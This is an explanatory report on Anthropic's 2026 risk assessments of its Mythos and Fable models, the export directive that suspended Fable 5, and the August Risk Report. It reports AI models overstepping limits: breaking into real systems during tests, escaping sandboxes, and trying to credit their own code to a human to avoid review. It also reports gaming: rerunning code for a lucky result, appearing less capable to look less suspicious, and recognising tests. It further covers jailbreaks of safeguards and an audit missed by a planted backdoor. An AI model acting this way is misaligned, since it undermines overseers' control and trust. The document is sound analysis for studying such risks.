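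The company did not believe that these errors posed significant safety risks with a model of this ability, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Its judgment about the risk is easier to accept for the deleted jobs, where people could see the damage, than for the training error. If training had taught the model to keep some things out of its reasoning, the reasoning records that Anthropic reads to check for problems would be less informative, and the company might not be able to tell.

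### The revision of April 10

Three days after publication, Anthropic changed the text. The grade stayed the same, but a promise about the future became much smaller.

The original version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) warned that the company would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, then added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so." A natural reading is that Anthropic could see how to keep the risk from its future models low. A critic objected in an online discussion that no company has such a path if AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects.

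In the revised text, Anthropic claims "an achievable path to significant improvement" for "at least the alignment failure modes" it had identified in Mythos Preview. The new wording is narrower in two ways. It covers problems already found in one model, such as reckless shortcuts, but doesn't address problems a later model might have. The goal is also now to reduce risks significantly rather than keep them low, and risks could fall significantly without becoming low. Anthropic's change log mentions the narrower scope but not the weaker goal.

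A passage near the end changed in the same direction. Anthropic had originally written that it saw no fundamental barriers to speeding up its safeguards enough, but later limited that claim to "current and near-future capability levels".

Another correction made clear that Anthropic's test of how well its training monitors catch cheating covered one key component, not the full system. The change log lists all of these edits, which is good practice, but the cover of the revised document is still dated April 7.

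### Withheld because of its cyber capability

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public mainly because people might misuse it to break into computer systems, rather than because its misalignment risk had gone up. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to hold the model back.

With little human guidance, Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and often turn them into working attacks. In one test, Anthropic gave it five tries at exploiting each of 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of Firefox. The test environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences. In earlier work on the same flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic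 removed those two from the test, the model still did better than its predecessors.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April on a simulated 32-step cyberattack, and the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, though an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high rate.

Anthropic also reported tests by outside partners it did not name. In one, Mythos Preview became the first leading model to complete an attack on a simulated company network, a task the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks from start to finish on its own. The simulations had no active defenders and few of the security tools a real company might use. The model failed to complete a simulated attack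 on industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test computer. Its scores were still rising when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker who let it process more might do better.

Anthropic offered access through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, to find and fix flaws before attackers learned to exploit them. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic had to choose who would get it first.

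The safeguards followed from that choice. Classifiers monitored three kinds of cyber activity: work that is almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; work that is sometimes innocent, such as developing an attack on a known flaw; and common work with some potential for harm, such as searching for flaws. They blocked none of it, because that would have hindered the defenders. Protection against cyber misuse therefore depended mostly on vetting partners, and a dishonest employee at one of them could have got a good deal of help before anyone stepped in. Anthropic did use blocking classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. For models on general release, it planned to block the first kind of cyber activity and, in many or most cases, the second.

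Limiting access also affected the misalignment grade. Because so few outsiders had the model, Anthropic left harm from outside use out of its assessment. The "very low" grade therefore applied to a model used mainly inside Anthropic, and might not have held if the same model had been released publicly. When Anthropic later released a model of this class to everyone, as Claude Fable 5, it had to make a new case. Anthropic also urged its Glasswing partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse.

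### What alignment tests can show

Most criticism of the misalignment grade concerns the first judgement, that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. In *mkatavic's Shortform*, a forum commenter pointed out that a model may score better on an alignment test because it is better aligned or because it has become better at hiding its faults. More capable models should be better at hiding them, so the commenter thought it seemed overconfident to read improved scores as improved alignment. The commenter would have trusted the results more if developers had used new tests for each generation of models and also run them on older models.

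Anthropic argues that a model with consistent harmful goals would find it difficult to hide them, because it would have to conceal them in thousands of tests, in its written reasoning and in months of ordinary work. Mythos Preview succeeded at concealing a side task 3.8% of the time, far too rarely to keep such goals hidden. In another test, it could not reliably keep a password secret over a long conversation.

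However, a deceptive model might do badly on such tests deliberately, since appearing bad at deception would be useful to it. Anthropic thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. But Mythos Preview did worse than the less capable Opus 4.6 on the password test and on a test of taking an action only very rarely, which surprised the company. In one transcript from a different test, the model chose a lower-scoring answer to look less suspicious. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the model could keep up such a pretence across many tests without leaving some trace in its reasoning. This is plausible, but it relies on the same written reasoning that the training error may have affected.

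Models can also recognise tests. Anthropic examined activity inside the network and found signs, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Researchers then suppressed that internal activity and ran tests again. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions, so awareness of testing seems to improve some scores. Deception and attempts to gain power, the behaviour that matters most here, changed little.

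The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview and a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research without being prompted to, and neither did. But it ran into the same problem, because every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the scenarios from real use. It called the result encouraging but not enough to conclude that models would never undermine safety work.

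Real use gives better evidence than a test, because a model doing real work has no test to recognise. Anthropic found the most concerning incidents in real use. But ordinary work seldom includes the strange or extreme situations in which a rare fault might appear. Anthropic's audits are better at finding a model with harmful goals in nearly everything it does, which it considers more dangerous, than one that behaves badly only in particular circumstances. To check the audits, its researchers trained a model to damage code under certain conditions. The audit did not detect it, though the monitoring system caught the harmful behaviour, and audits had succeeded in three earlier exercises. A clean audit is therefore fairly good evidence against a consistently hostile model, but much weaker evidence against a narrow, hidden fault.

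*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, makes the more mundane complaint that models often oversell their work, play down problems and sometimes cheat, especially on tasks that are hard to check. If a grader cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, training rewards both equally. An employee of an AI company replied that today's models do not scheme against their developers or seek power across many situations, though some people had expected them to by now. Another participant, who defended the post, agreed that current models are very unlikely to be serious adversaries, but did not think the public evidence settled how Mythos Preview behaves when it is trying to score well in training.

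The complaint applies directly to the first of Anthropic's six pathways, in which a model does safety research slightly badly many times over. A model could cause that harm without a secret plan. The system card describes how Mythos Preview, after it had finished speeding up a piece of software, ran about 160 more experiments. In many of them it reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded an outlier as a new best result. It disclosed this in its notes, so a reader could catch it. Anthropic's main protection is that people check such work, but it expects them to check less as its models become more reliable.

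## Claude Fable 5: release, government suspension and return

On June 9, 2026, two months after limiting Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a slightly more capable model, to the public. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it without a licence, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with an extra safeguard.

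### One model in two forms

Anthropic released one model in two forms, as it did again with the 5.1 versions in September. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, at first those in Project Glasswing, and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, went to everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier language models. Anthropic said the last of these was meant to avoid speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. It also hinders competitors.

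When a classifier detects one of these subjects in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal and the reason for it, unless they have set up a fallback.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, told customers that "releasing a model this capable comes with risks" and gave cybersecurity as an example of an area where people could misuse it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

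Anthropic's choice of comparisons made each product look like a small step. It compared Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview and found it modestly better at cyber tasks. It compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and found them about the same, because the classifiers kept routing the work to Opus 4.8. But the public now had a much stronger model than Opus 4.8 behind those classifiers. In a test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

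The claim that Fable 5 gave attackers no extra help therefore depended on the filter. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model had usually done some work by then.

### The risks in the system card

Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, as it had with earlier models, and judged that it did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than before. It wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

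These statements are compatible because CB-2 is about replacing rare experts. A model that makes an expert team faster and more likely to succeed may still not meet the threshold if the team needs its own experts. The threshold therefore does not cover a serious kind of help that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably give.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in AI models for 16 hours. Two of the general microbiologists' teams beat all three plant disease teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

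Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but there were only six teams and no comparison group without the model. Generalists would have taken at least the top two places one time in five by chance alone. Still, specialists should normally win on their own subject, so the result is a reasonable cause for concern.

Two weaknesses counted most against CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, carrying out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to draft plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it did not know whether they would work.

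Anthropic also argued that people need a lot of scientific and AI expertise to get the best results from the model. This eases concern about amateurs, but a well-resourced attacker could hire people with that expertise.

The company rated the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty. It also thought a determined and highly capable state might have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not believe such states were prioritizing this. Fable 5's classifiers would not protect against such a theft.

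The card's summary rates the risk from misalignment as "low", while its detailed assessment rates it as very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic probably meant the detailed version, since it describes the grade as unchanged and the company did not announce a move to "low" until August. Public release also added two pathways to harm, in which the model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic judged that neither raised the overall risk significantly.

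### Regressions

Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on several safety tests, and on some it also did worse than Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm handled appropriately | 54% | 70% | 61% |
| Malicious requests refused as a coding agent | 90.3% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Malicious requests refused when operating a computer | 85.7% | 93.8% | 81.7% |
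| Successful attacks through instructions hidden in web pages, with existing safeguards | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The suicide and self-harm result is the most worrying for ordinary users, although its margin of error is about 14 points. Among other faults, the model suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute. After Anthropic changed the standing instructions for Fable 5 in its own chat app, the score there rose to 96%. Developers who build their own products have to add similar instructions. Anthropic also developed stronger safeguards that stopped every web attack in the test, and planned to introduce them across its products.

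Mythos 5 also took reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. In one case inside Anthropic, it tried to credit its own code to a human so the change would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it. Its written reasoning had become denser and, on rare occasions, almost illegible, which makes it harder for people to monitor.

Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Its review called the section fair but added that staff had expected some of the regressions as a consequence of improving other things. The review is useful because the main text doesn't explain those trade-offs, but it can't replace an outside review, since the company's own model wrote it.

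### The safeguards at launch

Before Fable 5's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual harmful questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

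Other results were better. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, rather than those on Fable 5, and found no universal jailbreak. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts but did not claim that they were unbreakable.

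### From the directive to the return

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public release | Release to vetted partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Government approves access for some US organisations |
| June 30 | Government lifts controls | Government lifts controls |
| July 1 | Back worldwide | Back for some US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

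Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models needed controls. In *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, Dasgupta (2026) identified the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting civilian goods and technology with military uses.

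According to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, the fear was that people could get around the models' safeguards.

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export (a "deemed export"), so blocking users outside the United States would not have been enough. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered even its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all customers.

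Limiting access to American companies would not have solved the problem either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warned that a company's internal tools might send requests to the model automatically. A foreign employee could then use Fable 5 without logging in to it.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped working at 9:59pm.

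Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the form with fewer safeguards. Anthropic already knew who its Mythos 5 customers were, so the government could approve a list of US organisations, which it could not do for the general public.

On June 30, the government lifted the controls on both models after the Commerce Department reviewed its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day.

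Anthropic originally included Fable 5 in its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans at no extra cost until June 22, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the new terms:

| Plan | July 1 to July 7 | After July 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | Included, for up to half the weekly usage limit | Usage credits |
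| Max | Included, for up to half the weekly usage limit | Usage credits |
| Team | Included, for up to half the weekly usage limit | Usage credits |
| Some Enterprise plans | Included, for up to half the weekly usage limit | Usage credits |

Subscribers got about eleven days of included access in total, instead of the fourteen Anthropic first offered. These limits rationed use by price and plan, regardless of a customer's nationality or purpose.

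### What Anthropic changed

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government issued the order. But this is Anthropic's account, not a published CAISI finding.

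The company also promised to warn the government more quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to give it earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards. It set up a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. It later changed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, and released versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

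### What caused the order

The bypass is the best-supported cause. Anthropic wrote that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (Tech Times, 2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. The fix also supports this explanation, since Anthropic's main technical change before the model returned was to block the bypass. Anthropic did not announce changes to its biology safeguards or weight security at that point.

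Anthropic's disclosures alone do not seem to have caused the order. The company had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so officials probably already knew a good deal about the model. Anthropic had also described Mythos Preview's cyber abilities in April without prompting a similar order, though only vetted partners could use that model. However, the Fable 5 system card had been public for only three days, which is too short to conclude that officials had read it and seen no reason to act.

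However, the disclosures may have made the bypass seem more serious. Lutnick's order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had access without Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so a way around those safeguards was not a new reason to worry about Mythos 5. Controlling both models makes more sense if the government was concerned about their shared capability, which Anthropic had described in detail. But officials may have included both because they were the same model. The government did not state its reason, so it is fair to say that the bypass triggered the order, but only plausible that the disclosures contributed.

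### Was it justified?

Supporters of the order could argue that a credible report of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards deserved an urgent response. Fable 5 gave the public the same model as Mythos 5 behind those safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The UK testers had extended their own jailbreak from single answers to several steps of a task in about two days, so a government that waited for a universal jailbreak might have acted too late.

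Anthropic itself had reasoned similarly when it gave Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out a danger. A temporary shutdown can also be reversed, while the damage from a major cyberattack may be permanent.

Anthropic objected that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still does not reach the dangerous material. It says the Amazon researchers got only as far as this safety margin. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model, which US controls on Anthropic would not keep from foreign users.

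This argument is strong for the examples in the report, but weaker for what the same technique might have achieved on harder tasks, where Fable 5 would be further ahead of the other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to a Mythos-class model, but most of the public evidence for that comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose because it had confidentially filed to go public only weeks earlier.

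Anthropic's complaint about the process is harder to answer. When the company shut the models down, it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would stop across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and a technical basis.

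Nationality was also a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. If Anthropic had been able to check it, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 while foreign security researchers lost access. A short pause to investigate seems defensible given what the government knew, but an open-ended ban without a public explanation is much harder to defend, particularly for a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people.

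### The standard it left behind

Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Lutnick did not specify how serious a bypass must be to justify such an order, or how well a safeguard must work before the government will lift it. Anthropic's 99% figure describes its repair, and neither side presented it as a required minimum.

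Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on added ability. The UK testers' jailbreak might score higher on range of attacks, since it worked in more than one area of cyber offence.

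The proposal is voluntary, and it sets no score at which a government should intervene. The first criterion also depends on what other tools can do at the time. As rival models improve, the same jailbreak would get a lower score, even if it remained just as useful to an attacker.

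## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: from very low to low

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report and raised its grade for the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did not release a new model with the report. The misalignment analysis focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2. Mythos 5 was already in use in June, when Anthropic graded this risk "very low". Model 2 was an internal model that the public could not use.

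Mythos 5 had not changed since June, but Anthropic had learned more about how its models behave. On July 30, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", but it raised the grade to "low", mainly because it had become less certain.

### What version 3 of the policy requires

Anthropic publishes these reports under its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The policy combines periodic Risk Reports with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work. It has rules on what the reports contain, what Anthropic may redact and how outsiders review them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a report is due every three to six months, and the basic design principle is flexibility.

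Anthropic sets the roadmap's goals itself. In April, it announced that it had met two of them by launching a group of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how new data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Later that month, it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

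Version 3 also dropped a promise that many people had understood to mean that Anthropic would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its competitors carried on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the drafting accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". thezvi objected that the company had broken promises people had relied on in important decisions. Researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, were more sympathetic. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic used its new freedom and how other companies reacted.

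Because of this change, a worse risk grade does not necessarily slow Anthropic down. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Outsiders could ask under the old policy whether Anthropic had met the conditions for continuing, but now they mostly have to judge whether its argument is convincing.

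### Which ratings changed

The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three dangers Anthropic assessed: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. Automated R&D means using AI to build better AI, which could increase AI's capabilities faster than people can make it safe.

Some press coverage confused these categories. In Anthropic's numbering, threat model 1 is misalignment, including misalignment that leads to catastrophe, and threat model 2 is automated R&D. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) instead described "Threat Model 1" as catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, and "Threat Model 2" as smaller hazards, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems. It reported that the rating for Threat Model 2 had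 risen. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the mistake. A reader of either article would think that Anthropic had become more worried about a minor problem.

The February and August grades are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic called the first threat model "Sabotage" in its February report and rebuilt the argument for August. Misalignment can include recklessness as well as the deliberate harm that "sabotage" suggests.

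ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, pointed out that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons had worsened too, though it went no higher than low. Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. It therefore began in the same month that Anthropic introduced these filters as the main new safeguard for Claude Opus 4.

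The Next Web considered this gap more serious than the misalignment grade. It affected contractors' conversations, which is less alarming than leaving the filters off for the public, but Anthropic did not notice it for most of a year. A system card can describe a safeguard accurately without showing that it runs everywhere the company uses the model.

### The argument about misalignment

Anthropic sets out its case in eight claims. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in particular circumstances.

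| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do harm without anyone noticing |
| 2 | The expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not discovered is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that it has not discovered is low |
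| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent or limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent or limit catastrophic harm from undiscovered pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | Its account of how models could cause catastrophe is complete enough |
| 8 | The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low |

Claim 6 is one of the weakest. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were hostile in nearly everything it did and the company had not found out. The low grade for this danger therefore depends mostly on claim 3, that no such model exists. If such a model were five times as likely as Anthropic believes, this part of the risk would be five times as high.

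Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3. It judges hidden, pervasive misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models, and somewhat unlikely based on its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour. It also considers it somewhat unlikely that the current models' training caused such misalignment, and it found none in its alignment tests. No single reason is enough to support "very unlikely". All four together might be enough, but they overlap. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models also came partly from alignment tests, so a weakness in those tests would affect more than one of the reasons.

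For claim 5, Anthropic separates reversible from irreversible damage. It also considers customers' use of its models, which it had left out in April when only a few partners had Mythos Preview. It thinks customers' use is less likely than its own to lead to catastrophe, but that safeguards on customers' use are only somewhat likely to help. This distinction is reasonable because a company can watch its own systems more closely than its customers'.

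As with the April grade, most of the argument is weaker if Anthropic has underestimated how well its models can act in secret. Here, that mistake would weaken claims 3 to 6, which all rely on claim 1. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the limitations of its argument. It also warns that abilities or behaviour might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

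Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an outside review of this argument for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. On that basis, a reader can accept the grade and still doubt that the eight claims prove it.

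### The July incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the three incidents behind the new grade. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. An outside company's misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access, and they broke into real computer systems.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

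At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the setup. In a letter to Congress, it called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked back that statement, according to a critic whose list thezvi reproduced. By August 31, it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems. The models had reasoned towards the conclusion that suited them and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

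The later account fits the evidence better. The faulty setup explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there, and in the British case there was no accidental connection.

The incidents also give some reason to doubt the safeguards. In an August 10 letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. If nobody stopped the models during the hacks, the incidents count against claim 5 as well as claim 2. They count only partly against claim 5, because Anthropic's argument about safeguards concerns normal use, and these were tests in an outside company's environment with some protections removed.

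Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, so three incidents is a rate of about one in 47,000. Most of those runs may have given the model no way to reach a real system. If only a few hundred gave it a way, the rate per opportunity would be closer to one in a hundred. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked which models, dates and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now say that there had been no other incidents. It also asked how one model had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come to succeeding.

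Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reported that Anthropic had temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and had added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection.

### Models the public could not use

The report covers models up to July 15, including two successors to Mythos 5 called Model 1 and Model 2. Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks relevant to internal use", though a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Axios reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2.

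Covering internal models is probably the most useful thing a Risk Report adds to a system card, since some of the worst misalignment scenarios involve a developer's own systems. thezvi had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind after reading this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

However, the information went out of date quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Because reports come out every three to six months, staff could be using a model two generations newer than the one in the latest report.

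### Moving a threshold as models approach it

Between its February and August reports, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated R&D and for novel biological and chemical weapons (CB-2). Its models were getting close to both. It had already called the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than before, and in August it was less confident that its models were below the R&D threshold. ai.rud.is attributed part of that drop in confidence to models scoring too high on the company's best task-based tests for the results to be informative.

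A developer's incentive to move a threshold is strongest just before a model crosses it. By then, the developer also knows much more about what the danger looks like and which tests can detect it. A definition written years earlier may prove vague or measure the wrong thing, so a ban on revisions would not make the thresholds more reliable.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and concluded that it did not adequately support its finding on automated R&D. METR thought that Anthropic's staff survey had too few people and poorly framed questions, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. In August, Anthropic's R&D threshold used "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" as its measure. This could capture such a speedup, because AI could cause a doubling while people still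 directed the research.

A numerical threshold is easier to check than a verbal one, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic will reach a doubling sooner if it measures from a slow period than from a fast one.

CB-2 has no comparable number. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had experts use the model on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. thezvi agreed, but asked what result would have led the company to decide otherwise. Without an answer, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision has made the threshold harder to reach.

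Anthropic could settle much of the doubt by judging the same model against both the old and new wording and publishing both results. Readers would then know whether the revision had changed the outcome, as it would have if the model met only the old threshold.

### The grade after August

Anthropic kept the misalignment grade at low for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, for Opus 5.5 on September 22, and for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It again released the Fable version to the public, and organisations could apply for vetted access to Mythos.

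For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reviewed the August claims and recorded what had changed. According to thezvi, the model's stronger covert capabilities weakened claim 1. Its greater ability also weakened the evidence from alignment tests for claims 3 and 4. Anthropic considered the other claims unchanged and kept the grade because it thought it had more evidence than it needed for its conclusions.

This makes each card much easier to compare with the last. But thezvi worried it would also make the old argument hard to give up, since Anthropic could dismiss each small change separately. OpenAI had tried to avoid this problem with ChatGPT agent by counting several small improvements together. If Anthropic keeps publishing cards this way, it would help to consider together everything that has weakened the argument since August.

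Results did improve sharply in tests of whether models break out of a sandbox (a closed test environment). Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it. In most of them, a model could complete the task only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox.

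| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The test is relevant to the July incidents because a model that stays within its limits usually has to accept failure, which Mythos 5 often did not do. Most of the improvement had already come with Opus 5.5, and the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is small enough to be due to chance.

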